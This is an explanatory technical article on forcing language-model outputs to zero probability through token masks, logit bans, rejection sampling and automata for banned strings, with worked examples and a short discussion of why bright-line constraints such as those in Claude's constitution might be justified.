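# Token masks, logit bans and rejection sampling: ruling out language-model outputs by giving them zero probability

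## How a language model chooses its words, and where an option can be ruled out

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every fragment that could come next. To generate an answer, software draws one fragment at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers who build on such models often need to rule out certain outputs, such as a malformed data record that would crash the program reading it, a request to a web address that does not exist, or a particular word. Ruling out an output requires giving it a probability of exactly zero. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that instructions in the prompt make unwanted outputs rarer but do not exclude them.

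An *exact-zero veto* is a rule that gives an option probability zero, regardless of its other scores. No other part of the system can then bring the option back, because zero times any preference is still zero. A developer can apply the rule either before the software draws the next fragment of text or after it has produced a finished text.

### From scores to a drawn token

The fragments are called *tokens*. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match words, often with a space attached. In the book's German example, the 12-word title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern vocabularies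 often exceed 100,000 entries.

At each step the network computes one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so a function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. The software then draws a token, as if rolling a die weighted by these numbers, and repeats the whole procedure until it draws a special end marker or hits a length limit. (It could also take the most probable token every time. Jurafsky and Martin report that this "greedy" method gives generic and repetitive text, which is why random drawing is the usual choice.)

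Their running example is the prompt "So long and thanks for", with four candidate words. The table below uses their words and logits and adds an end marker with an invented logit of −1, for a vocabulary of five tokens. The last column shows the same step with *all* banned.

| Token | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Probability | Probability with *all* banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.422 | 0 |
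| the | 0.9 | 2.460 | 0.313 | 0.542 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.141 | 0.243 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.077 | 0.134 |
| end marker | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

To ban *all*, the software sets that word's logit to minus infinity before applying softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, *all* gets zero probability and adds nothing to the denominator. The sum of the exponentials falls from 7.86 to 4.54, so every other probability grows by the same factor, about 1.73. *The* therefore remains 2.2 times as likely as *your*.

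The *support* of a distribution is the set of options with probability above zero. Here the support shrinks from five tokens to four. This requires the infinity, because softmax gives every option a probability above zero when all scores are finite. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats this property as a limitation and proposes a different function to avoid it. Printed tables can hide the property by rounding. For example, a common setting called the temperature divides all logits by a constant before softmax, and at a temperature of 0.1 the textbook's figure rounds the probabilities of *your* and *that* to 0. The formula gives *that* a probability of about four in a hundred million, so it is still in the support. Subtracting a large finite penalty from a token's logit also leaves the token in the support, and the next section compares finite penalties with infinite ones.

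Exact zeros are nonetheless common in ordinary text generation, even when nothing is being banned. Many systems draw only from the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k sampling), or from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ (top-p sampling). With $k = 2$, the table above would lose *your*, *that* and the end marker. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, encyclopedia articles and news through five open models and counted how often the writer's actual next token fell outside the cut-off. This happened for about 18% of tokens at $k = 10$ and about 8% at $k = 50$. These cut-offs are not vetoes in the sense used here, because they drop a token only when its score is low, while a veto on *all* excludes it at any score.

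### The probability of a whole output

Softmax covers a single step. The probability of a complete output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

$$P(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

These products sum to one over all finished outputs as long as generation always ends. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) guarantee this by making the model always emit the end marker once it reaches a maximum length.

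In an example from Lipkin and colleagues, the only tokens are *a* and *b*, and every output is two letters long. The first letter is *a* with probability 0.9. The second letter is *a* with probability 0.01 after an *a* and 0.99 after a *b*. A rule permits only outputs that end in *a*.

| Output | Step probabilities | Probability | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.009 | yes |
| ab | 0.9 × 0.99 | 0.891 | no |
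| ba | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | yes |
| bb | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 | no |

So the rule forbids the output that this model produces nine times out of ten. A ban on a single step can also control whole outputs, because an output's probability is a product and one factor of zero makes it zero. Ruling out a token at one point in the text therefore rules out every output with that token there.

### A veto before the draw

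The first place to rule out a token is between softmax and the draw. A *mask* is a list of the tokens whose probability the software sets to zero, recomputed at each step if necessary. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. At every step, the software passes the text so far to a checker. For each token in the vocabulary, the checker tests whether the text plus that token could still satisfy the rule, and returns a 1 if it could or a 0 if it couldn't. The software sets the probability of the tokens marked 0 to zero and draws from the rest. In the paper's experiments, the rules came from machine-readable descriptions of web services, and the masks eliminated illegal addresses, request methods and arguments.

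Write $h$ for the prompt together with the tokens drawn so far, and $m_h(v)$ for the digit that the mask gives token $v$. The masked distribution is

$$q(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v \mid h)\, m_h(v)}{\alpha(h)}, \qquad \alpha(h) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid h)\, m_h(v),$$

and the veto is the statement that $q(v \mid h) = 0$ whenever $m_h(v) = 0$. Overwriting logits with minus infinity gives exactly this $q$.

The subscript on $m_h$ matters because whether a token is allowed usually depends on the text before it. In another example from Lipkin and colleagues, no word may exceed five letters. After "north", the mask has to remove "ern" and "east" because either would make the word too long, but it can allow "east" at the start of a new word.

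The denominator $\alpha(h)$ is the *permitted mass*, the total probability that the model gave, before masking, to the tokens the mask allows at this step. In the five-token example, banning the token *all* leaves a permitted mass of 0.578. In the two-letter example, the mask allows both letters at the first step because each can still lead to a permitted output, so the permitted mass is 1. At the second step, the mask allows only *a*, and the permitted mass is 0.01 if the first letter was *a* and 0.99 if it was *b*.

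The permitted mass $\alpha(h)$ can be near zero in practice too. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve a small equation and required the answer in JSON, a data format whose records open with a curly brace. Models tend to begin such answers in prose, so the brace starts out improbable. The format's rules permitted about 1% of the vocabulary at a typical step, and the permitted mass was close to zero for the early tokens and below 0.53 throughout. Rescaling multiplies each permitted token's probability by $1/\alpha(h)$, so a permitted mass of 0.01 makes each of these tokens a hundred times more probable.

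A mask acts on individual tokens, but the rule a developer cares about usually applies to the whole output. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that the product of the mask's ones and zeros along an output is 1 if the complete output satisfies the rule and 0 if it violates it. A single 0 at any step therefore gives the output probability zero. This relies on the checking component correctly identifying, at every step, which continuations can still succeed. That is easy for two-letter strings but can be hard for other rules.

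### A veto after the output is finished

The other place for a veto is at the end. The software lets the model write a whole output with no restriction, checks it, and returns it if it passes. If it fails, the software throws it away and starts again from the prompt. This is *rejection sampling*. Let $c(y)$ be 1 for a permitted output and 0 for a forbidden one. The share of the model's unrestricted outputs that pass the check is the *acceptance rate*,

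$$G = \sum_{y} P(y)\, c(y),$$

which in the two-letter example is 0.009 + 0.099 = 0.108.

What comes out of the loop follows from a short calculation. The chance of returning a given permitted output $y$ on the first try is $P(y)$. The chance of returning it on the second try is $(1-G)P(y)$, since the first try must have failed; on the third it is $(1-G)^2P(y)$, and so on. The series adds up to

$$P^{*}(y) = \frac{P(y)\, c(y)}{G}.$$

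This is the *restricted target*, the model's own distribution over whole outputs, limited to the permitted ones and rescaled to sum to one. It gives *aa* a probability of 0.083 and *ba* a probability of 0.917. The veto is the condition that $P^{*}(y) = 0$ whenever $c(y) = 0$. The distribution is called a target because researchers use it as a goal. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this goal as a condition on ratios, requiring that the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted outputs stay the same after the restriction. In the example, *ba* is eleven times as likely as *aa* both before the restriction and under $P^{*}$.

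Rejection sampling meets this condition exactly, but it needs an average of $1/G$ draws per returned output, a little over nine in the example. About 3% of the time, the loop would discard the first thirty outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of rejections has no guaranteed limit, and that the problem grows when the rule requires something the model seldom produces. Parys and colleagues put acceptance below 1% in many tasks with strict formats, which means an average of more than a hundred draws per usable output.

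The two vetoes also apply the zero probability at different stages. A mask prevents the model from generating the forbidden text at all, whereas under rejection sampling the model still writes *ab* in 89% of its attempts and the zero applies only to what the loop releases. That is good enough for many purposes, but an application that displays words as they arrive would have to hold back all the text until it had been checked.

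Masking needs the probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, while rejection sampling needs only finished texts and a program that can check them. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) had to exclude commercial services such as OpenAI's because they did not expose these probabilities. Providers have since built masking for structured formats into their own services, as Reddy and colleagues mention.

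Neither formula is enough to tell whether a veto works, and four questions remain. The first is which outputs the zero covers. The ban in the first table removes the token *all* but still permits the capitalised *All* and the word *everything*. The second is how the zero affects the remaining options. Masking and rejection sampling can forbid exactly the same outputs and still give the permitted ones different probabilities, because the mask rescales at each step and the restricted target rescales once, over whole outputs. The third is how much computation the veto takes. A mask requires checking a large vocabulary at every step, while rejection sampling generates outputs that are then discarded. The fourth is whether any permitted option remains. Both formulas divide by the probability of what the rule permits, so if that probability is zero, they define no distribution.

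## Probability zero compared with a large penalty

Masking and rejection sampling both multiply the model's probabilities by one or zero. A developer can also use a multiplier such as 0.001, which makes an output rare but still possible. The choice between zero and a very small multiplier rarely matters over a single step. It starts to matter when generation runs for thousands of steps, when several rules apply at once, or when other software does arithmetic with the resulting probabilities.

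### Multiplying scores and adding them

In *Products of Experts*, Hinton (1999) proposed combining several models of the same data, which he called experts, by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to one. In one of his examples, one expert ensures that the tenses in a sentence agree and another that the subject and verb agree in number, so a sentence needs a reasonable probability under both. The common alternative was a mixture, which takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Sampling from a mixture amounts to picking one expert at random and generating the whole sentence from it, so the sentence can violate the other expert's constraint.

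Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply the product to language models. One factor is the model's own probability $P(y)$ for a whole output $y$. The others are scores from any number of judges, where a judge can be a type-checker for program code, a trial run of that code, or a second language model that rates the text. Each score is zero or more, and $\Phi(y)$ is their product. The combined distribution is

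$$g(y) = \frac{P(y)\,\Phi(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\Phi(y).$$

If every judge returns only 0 or 1, then $g$ is the restricted target and $Z$ is the acceptance rate. An exact-zero veto is therefore a score of zero from one judge in a product of experts.

Hinton wrote in 1999 that the other experts would rule out violations "by their low probability", which is still above zero. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) allows an expert to return any positive score, not just a probability. Its training method moves through the possible data in random steps, and Hinton recommends techniques that keep every data point's probability above zero so that the steps do not get stuck.

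A developer who trusts some judges more than others can weight them. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes the two standard ways to combine weighted forecasts. Linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean: it raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product. The same formulas work for scores. Suppose one judge, with weight 0.99, rates a draft's quality, and another, with weight 0.01, checks whether it follows a rule. Draft A scores 0.95 for quality and breaks the rule. Draft B scores 0.70 for quality and gets a full score of 1 for following the rule.

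| How the scores combine | Rule score of draft A | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.000001 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The weighted sum ranks the draft that breaks the rule first. The geometric mean excludes it, because zero to any positive power is zero. But if the rule judge returns 0.000001 instead of zero, the draft that breaks the rule ranks first again. At weight 0.01, that score contributes a factor of $0.000001^{0.01} = 10^{-0.06}$, or about 0.87, so a score that marks the draft as almost certainly forbidden lowers its total score by only 13%. A judge's weight greatly changes the effect of its small scores, but a score of zero always excludes the draft unless the developer sets the weight to zero, which removes the judge.

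### What a finite penalty leaves behind

Subtracting a finite penalty $b$ from a token's logit multiplies the token's exponential by $e^{-b}$, so a token that started with probability $p$ ends with

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-b}}{p\,e^{-b} + 1 - p}.$$

The table covers a token that the model would otherwise choose 90% of the time. The last column gives the chance that the token appears at least once in 1,000 such steps, assuming the steps are independent.

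| Subtracted from the logit | Probability at one step | At least once in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | practically certain |
| 5 | 5.7% | practically certain |
| 10 | 0.04% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.000002% | 0.002% |
| 100 | about $3 \times 10^{-43}$ | about $3 \times 10^{-40}$ |
| infinity | 0 | 0 |

Small probabilities add up over a long output or over many users. A developer who knows a token's starting probability can easily calculate a large enough penalty. If the token starts at 90% at each of 1,000 independent steps, a penalty of about 23 keeps the total risk below one in a million. If it starts at 99.9999%, the penalty has to be about 35. In real text, a token would not have the same high probability a thousand times in a row, and steps depend on one another. No finite penalty works for every starting probability, because a high enough logit can always outweigh it.

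A finite adjustment is the right choice when the aim is only to prefer some tokens over others. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), Cohen, Samanta and colleagues learned one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary and added the same adjustments to the logits at every step. This raised the share of problems that the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved in a 5,000-problem mathematics benchmark from 30.3% to 33.1%.

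The derivation by Cohen and colleagues also shows how a penalty becomes a ban. They look for the distribution over outputs that maximises the average reward minus $\tau$ times a measure of how far the distribution has moved from the base model. The solution multiplies the base probability of each output by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the output's reward, and rescales. For a finite negative reward, $\tau$ determines how much of the model's original preference a given penalty can cancel. They then set the reward to minus infinity for a wrong answer and to zero for a right one. This makes the multiplier 0 or 1 at any value of $\tau$, and the solution is the restricted target with "correct answer" as the rule. Their finite list can only approximate that distribution, and the adjusted model still gets two thirds of the problems wrong.

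### The extreme setting in practice

Commercial services offer finite penalties under the name logit bias. According to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, a developer can assign any token a number from −100 to 100, which the service adds to the token's logit before the draw. Values like −100 "should result in a ban", though the exact effect varies by model and newer reasoning models may not support every setting. But an OpenAI help page says that −100 will block a token "in most cases". In the help page's first example, *time* is banned after the prompt "Once upon a", and the model continues with "midnight dreary". In another, OpenAI wanted the word *microwave* to appear in recipes. A bias of +1 often had no visible effect and +10 produced the word too often, so OpenAI settled on +5.

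Whether a penalty of −100 amounts to zero probability depends on how the computer stores numbers. The value of $e^{-100}$ is about $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$. The 64-bit format can store this, since its smallest positive numbers lie below $10^{-300}$. The 32-bit format has full precision down to about $10^{-38}$ and stores smaller numbers, down to about $10^{-45}$, less precisely. It can therefore store $e^{-100}$ approximately, but some software and chips round all numbers in this lower range to zero for speed. Both common 16-bit formats round $e^{-100}$ to exactly zero.

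Software normally subtracts the highest logit at each step before it computes the exponentials, so a penalized token's probability depends on how far its adjusted logit is below the highest one. With a penalty of 100, a token that started 10 above all the others ends up 90 below the highest of them and keeps a tiny probability in 32-bit arithmetic. A token that started 10 below the highest ends up 110 below it and gets a probability of exactly zero.

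Nobody will ever see a token with probability $10^{-43}$ come up by chance. But a large penalty and a probability of zero have different effects when something else removes the alternatives. Suppose a developer puts −100 on *all* in the five-token example of the previous section, and a mask then removes the other four tokens. Softmax over the one remaining token gives it probability 1, so the "banned" word is certain to come out. With minus infinity, no distribution would be left to draw from, and the software would have to stop or report an error. Which result is better depends on the application, but a developer who believes that −100 is a ban will not expect the word to appear.

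Some software distinguishes between banning a token and penalizing it. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on a user's own hardware, accepts *false* instead of a number as a token's logit bias. Its documentation, in the code change *server : allow to specify tokens as strings in logit_bias*, states that *false* ensures the model never produces the token, whereas −1.0 only decreases its likelihood. Rust Digger, a catalogue of software packages, reproduces a help text in which the option to ignore the end marker sets that marker's bias to minus infinity.

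### How vetoes combine

Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the 0-or-1 checks for two rules. Their product is 1 only where both checks return 1, so applying both vetoes leaves only the outputs that both rules permit. The order doesn't matter, since $c_1c_2 = c_2c_1$. Repeating a veto has no further effect, but repeating a finite penalty doubles it, which can happen by accident when two parts of a system enforce the same rule.

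Order does matter when one of the steps isn't a fixed multiplier. For example, which tokens top-k sampling drops depends on which others remain. In the five-token example, banning *all* and then keeping the two most probable tokens leaves *the* and *your*, but keeping the top two first and then banning *all* leaves only *the*. The help text that Rust Digger reproduces lists a default order for such steps, starting with top-k, which the user can change.

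Later multiplication can't restore a vetoed option, because its probability stays at zero. Likewise, adding 100 to a logit of minus infinity still gives minus infinity, whereas a bonus of 100 exactly cancels a penalty of 100 from another component. Averaging, however, can restore a vetoed option. If a later component averages the vetoed distribution equally with the original one, in which the word *all* had probability 0.422, the word returns with probability 0.211. A developer who combines models by averaging therefore has to apply the veto after averaging.

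Loula and colleagues require that if a judge gives zero to a partial text, it also gives zero to every continuation of that text. The judge may therefore return zero only when no continuation can succeed. For example, a JSON record that breaks off before its closing brace is not valid JSON, but a judge that returned zero for that reason would also rule out every complete record, since each is incomplete until its closing brace is generated. A low positive score leaves those continuations possible, because a better score on the finished text can still replace it.

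### When a zero breaks other calculations

Researchers often want to measure how far a restriction has moved a model from its original behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions over outputs drawn from the first. If $Q$ gives zero to anything that $P$ can produce, the ratio has a zero in its denominator and the divergence is infinite. This happens in the two-letter example, where the model writes *ab* with probability 0.891 and the restricted target $P^*$ gives it zero. In the other direction the measure is finite. Every permitted output is $1/G$ times as likely under $P^*$ as under $P$, where $G$ is the acceptance rate of 0.108, so $D(P^* \,\|\, P) = \ln(1/0.108)$, or about 2.2. A paper that reports a divergence for a vetoed model therefore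 has to specify the direction.

With a finite penalty on the forbidden outputs, the KL divergence is finite in both directions, but $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ grows with the penalty. In this example, it is 6.7 for a penalty of 10 and 87 for a penalty of 100.

Mistaken zeros do the most damage in a weighted geometric mean of experts' distributions. Hinton points out that the mean's divergence from the true distribution is never larger than the weighted average of the experts' own divergences. But if a single expert with a positive weight, however small, gives zero probability to something that does occur, both quantities are infinite. The inequality still holds but no longer guarantees anything.

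Importance weights have a related problem. They let a program draw from one distribution and estimate averages under another, by weighting each draw by its probability under the second divided by its probability under the first. A program can draw from $P$ to estimate averages under $P^*$, because *ab* gets weight $0/0.891 = 0$. The reverse fails when the program draws from $P^*$, because the weight of *ab* would be $0.891/0$. The program never draws *ab*, so it never attempts this division and raises no error. It would estimate that none of the model's outputs end in *b*, when 89.2% do, and more draws would not correct the estimate.

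The sampling distribution can therefore give zero probability only to outputs that also have zero probability under the target. Loula and colleagues meet this condition by masking with only the rules that take little computation to check, while their target applies both those rules and the ones that take more. Cohen and colleagues divide by the base model's probability for each token, so they assume that every token has a positive probability, as softmax ensures when the logits are finite. If the base model's provider had masked some tokens, their method could not be used to learn anything about those tokens.

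Cohen and colleagues' formula takes the logarithm of a score estimated from sampled answers. They add a small constant to every estimate to avoid banning tokens by accident. Without it, a token that never appeared in a correct sample would have an estimate of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and the method would ban the token permanently for lack of data.

### When a veto is justified

The argument for using zero probability instead of a penalty assumes that software can recognise the forbidden output exactly, that nobody should trade the ban against any other benefit, and that a permitted alternative always exists. If all three assumptions hold, zero probability removes a risk that every finite penalty leaves in place, without sacrificing anything worthwhile. The first assumption fails when the model expresses banned content in other words, and the third fails when the combined rules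 leave no permitted output. The second is partly a claim about values, so measuring the software is not enough to settle it.

The second premise is usually true for formats, because a malformed record is useless however good its contents are. It is harder to defend for content, and people have argued about it in relation to the conduct of AI models. In *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document about how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, the company asks Claude to weigh most considerations against each other but also lists "hard constraints", which are things Claude should never do. Anthropic instils these constraints by training, and a trained model still gives every token a positive probability, so they are not exact-zero vetoes. But the reasons for having them are relevant to this premise.

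Anthropic argues that bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test. Zero probabilities are also easier to test, since a reviewer can confirm them by reading the mask, whereas a token at 0.04% takes about 2,450 draws on average to appear once. Zvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a further reason from the constitution. Anthropic wants Claude's ethics to operate within the hard constraints mainly because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude's new constitution* argues that a model allowed to weigh reasons can always offer a complicated justification for something suspicious, and some of the staff will accept it. The commenter proposes training for obedience instead, arguing that this gives people a bright line they can act on together once the model crosses it.

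These arguments apply even if the forbidden output does only finite harm, as long as the scores that favor it are unreliable. Suppose that wrongly producing the output does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly withholding it. An exception is then worthwhile only if the scores are right more than 99.9% of the time when they outweigh the penalty. A developer who trusts them less than that should never allow an exception.

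The argument against the premise is that rule-writers can't foresee every situation. Anthropic concedes that people or models can apply bright lines poorly in unforeseen situations, or follow them too rigidly. For example, a shop might ban a rival's brand name from its assistant's answers. If a customer asks which battery pack to stop using after a safety recall, and the correct answer is the rival's, a veto prevents the assistant from giving it. With a logit penalty of 10, a name that the model considers 99.9999% likely would still appear about 98% of the time.

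A finite penalty on a token permits exceptions without distinguishing the good ones from the bad. Whether a word overcomes the penalty depends on its logit, which measures how strongly the preceding text points to the word, not how much good the word would do. A prankster who asks the assistant to repeat the brand name fifty times can push the logit as high as the worried customer does. Weighing the reasons for an exception would require a separate judge to score them, and that judge would have to be reliable.

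If someone can describe an exception in advance, it is better to narrow the ban. The shop can permit the brand name in answers about recalls and keep its probability at zero everywhere else. The software then has to recognise questions about recalls, which makes the first premise harder to satisfy. For unforeseen exceptions, the developer still has to rely on the estimate above of how often the other scores would be right to override the ban. A penalty may be good enough for a brand name, since a wrong exception does little harm, but few scoring systems will be reliable enough to justify allowing any chance of an output that could do serious and irreversible harm.

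## Enforcing a ban on tokens, strings and grammars

People state bans in words, phrases and formats, but a language model generates tokens, so the software that enforces a ban has to translate it into rules about tokens. A careless translation gives zero probability to the wrong outputs. The crudest method bans a fixed list of tokens. Better methods also take into account the text before each token.

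### A fixed list of tokens

Suppose a developer wants the word *microwave* never to appear. Tokenizers treat a leading space and a capital letter as part of the token, so a vocabulary may contain one token for the word in mid-sentence, another for the word after an opening quotation mark, and capitalised versions of both. If the developer bans only one of these tokens, the model can still produce the others.

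Listing all four is still not enough, because the model can also write *micro* and then *wave*. A nine-letter word has eight gaps between its letters, and each can be cut or left uncut, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to split it. Most of these splits need pieces that the vocabulary lacks. But Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that a vocabulary contains every individual character, so the split into nine single letters always works. To exclude *microwave*, a fixed list therefore has to include at least one of its single-letter tokens and at least one piece from every other split the vocabulary allows.

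Those pieces also appear in other words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *catatonic*, which the tokenizer splits into *cat* and *atonic*. Banning *cat* also blocks every other word that starts with that token. So a fixed list misses some spellings or blocks unrelated words, and in practice it often does both.

How much this matters depends on the length of the list. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had two open models play an Italian version of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using five forbidden ones. Its fixed list was much more likely to block too much than too little. It banned every token that was a prefix of a forbidden word's stem or started with that stem. The word *casa* (house) has the stem *cas*, so a rule like this also blocks a token for *castello* (castle).

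On 194 cards, the small model Gemma 3 4B followed the rules 34% of the time without being told the forbidden words, 91.2% when the prompt listed them, and 98.5% with the token list. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target word itself, which was not on the list. The larger gpt-oss-20b, which reasoned before answering, did worse with the list (92.3%) than with the prompt alone (97.4%), again mostly because it used the target word.

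Candussio and colleagues also tested whether another model could guess the target from the description, and found little overall difference between the methods. This is weak evidence that overblocking is harmless. The guessing model had the answer among its ten most likely tokens for at most a quarter of the descriptions, so scores had little room to fall, and the describing model was told to use no more than 30 words. Unlike a list with thousands of entries, a ban on five words also leaves most of the vocabulary available.

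### Strings that are forbidden only in context

A more precise rule masks a token only when it would complete a forbidden string. With *catatonic* banned, *cat* is always allowed, and *atonic* is masked only after *cat*. The software has to track how much of each forbidden string the text has already matched, which is harder to get right when the strings overlap.

If the strings "bone" and "once" are both forbidden, an *e* after "bon" completes the first. If *c* follows instead, the text ends in "onc", which is the start of the second. Software that dropped its failed match with "bone" and started afresh would miss the "once" in "bonce". A finite-state machine with seven states avoids this, because each state records the longest ending of the text so far that is also the beginning of a forbidden string.

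| State | Next letter and new state |
|---|---|
| nothing matched | *b* → b; *o* → o |
| b | *o* → bo |
| bo | *n* → bon |
| bon | *e* → forbidden; *c* → onc |
| o | *n* → on |
| on | *c* → onc |
| onc | *e* → forbidden |

For any letter not listed in a row, the machine goes to state b if the letter is *b*, to state o if it is *o*, and back to "nothing matched" otherwise. A machine like this, which reads one character at a time and stores only its current state, is a *finite automaton*. Aho and Corasick published the general construction in 1975. Researchers also use it outside language modeling. *Flexible RNA design under structure and sequence constraints using formal languages* (2013) keeps unwanted motifs out of RNA sequences by redirecting every transition that would complete a motif to a state from which no sequence is acceptable.

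To build the mask, the software runs each token's characters through the automaton from the current state and masks the token if it ever reaches "forbidden". After "bon", the token *ce* moves the automaton to "onc" and then to "forbidden", so the software masks it, but after "ban" the same token is allowed. Because the automaton processes characters, it no longer matters how the tokenizer split the text. Capital letters still need their own entries, or the software must first convert everything to lower case.

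The model can end its output at any point without completing a forbidden string, so a ban on plain strings never requires the software to look ahead. But it also blocks unrelated words, since "once" is part of "concept" and "concern". Restricting the ban to whole words avoids this, but whether "bone" is a whole word depends on what follows. The software therefore has to allow all four letters and then mask every token that would end the word, including spaces, full stops and the end marker. Only continuations such as *s* remain, and the model writes "bones". *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) examined this problem in Czech, where a model can still produce a word banned in its dictionary form by giving it a different ending.

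### Why the automaton grows, and how to avoid building it

For plain strings, the automaton stays manageable. It needs at most one state per character of the forbidden strings, plus the starting state, so a list of 8,000 phrases with 20 characters each gives at most 160,001 states. *On the complexity of computing the capacity of codes* likewise finds that the automaton's size is polynomial in the number and size of the patterns.

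Precomputing the effect of every token in every state can take a lot of memory. Asadulaev's *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) puts the size of such a table at three bytes per state-token pair. For the Qwen3.5 models, which have 248,000 tokens, an automaton of 104 states needs 77 MB and one of 1,970 states needs 1.5 GB. By the same formula, the 8,000 phrases could need about 119 GB.

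Patterns with variable parts can also make the automaton itself very large. A rule that forbids an *a* followed exactly ten places later by a *b* takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, because the automaton must record whether each of the last ten characters was an *a*. Combining rules multiplies their numbers of states in the worst case, so twenty rules with five states each could need $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion.

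Software can avoid all this by keeping a list of the partial matches in progress and updating it after each token, instead of building the combined machine. For the rule about *a* and *b*, ten yes-or-no entries replace the 1,024 states, and twenty separate rules need only twenty state numbers.

For plain strings, the mask covers tokens that contain a whole forbidden string and tokens that complete one begun earlier in the text. The software computes the first set once. It finds the second by looking up what each partly written string still lacks. If "bone" and "once" are forbidden, for example, then after "bon" the first lacks *e* and the second lacks *ce*, so the software masks every token that starts with *e* or *ce*. If it stores the vocabulary in alphabetical order, tokens with the same beginning sit next to each other, and it can skip the rest. This method takes a little more work at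 each step but uses much less memory.

The same method can enforce the opposite rule, allowing only the strings on a list. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) compiles an official list of package names into an automaton and masks every token that can't continue a listed name, so any name the model finishes is on the list. Here the software does have to look ahead, because a partial name is acceptable only if some listed name begins with it.

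For long lists of permitted strings, *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) uses the Aho–Corasick construction in reverse. The method stores the list in a tree, where strings with the same beginning share a branch, and searches the tree for the model's tokens. One pass finds every place where each token fits, and the resulting masks are identical to those of the ordinary automaton.

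### Going back and redrawing

A string mask acts only when the next token would complete the banned string, and by then the sentence may have few good ways to continue. For example, Paech and colleagues wanted to remove the cliché "voice barely above a whisper" from machine-written fiction. If the software masks *whisper* after "voice barely above a", the model has to finish the cliché with some other noun. It would be better not to start the phrase at all, but masking *voice* everywhere would damage many sentences that don't contain the cliché.

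The Antislop sampler waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared. It then deletes the text back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability at that position only, and draws again. Because the sampler checks text after it is generated, it also works for patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y", for any X and Y.

Paech and colleagues claimed at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations that their sampler suppresses more than 8,000 patterns without loss of quality, whereas token banning becomes unusable at 2,000. They tested both methods on Gemma 3 12B, using 1,000 story prompts and ban lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. For token banning, they used a logit bias of −100. With the sampler, none of the banned patterns appeared, and GPT-5 graded the writing slightly above the unrestricted model's 67.8 out of 100. With token banning and 8,000 patterns,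 the score fell to 28, and the texts were full of repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages.

This is good evidence that a ban needs context. Paech and colleagues did not test a string mask, so the result is not evidence that backtracking beats one. The other two methods they tested retrain the model. Finding no banned patterns in 1,000 stories is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.3% of stories.

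The sampler's strongest setting is not a true zero either. The software multiplies the first token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where the strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1, so the factor at full strength is $10^{-10}$. A filter called min-p then discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest one. This usually removes the penalised token completely, unless the alternatives are also extremely improbable. With the fraction at 0.1, a token that started at 99% remains at full strength only if no other token had a probability above about one in a billion. Paech and colleagues call this "effectively a hard ban", which is fair for stories, but like a logit bias of −100, it would fail if a strict format had already removed the alternatives.

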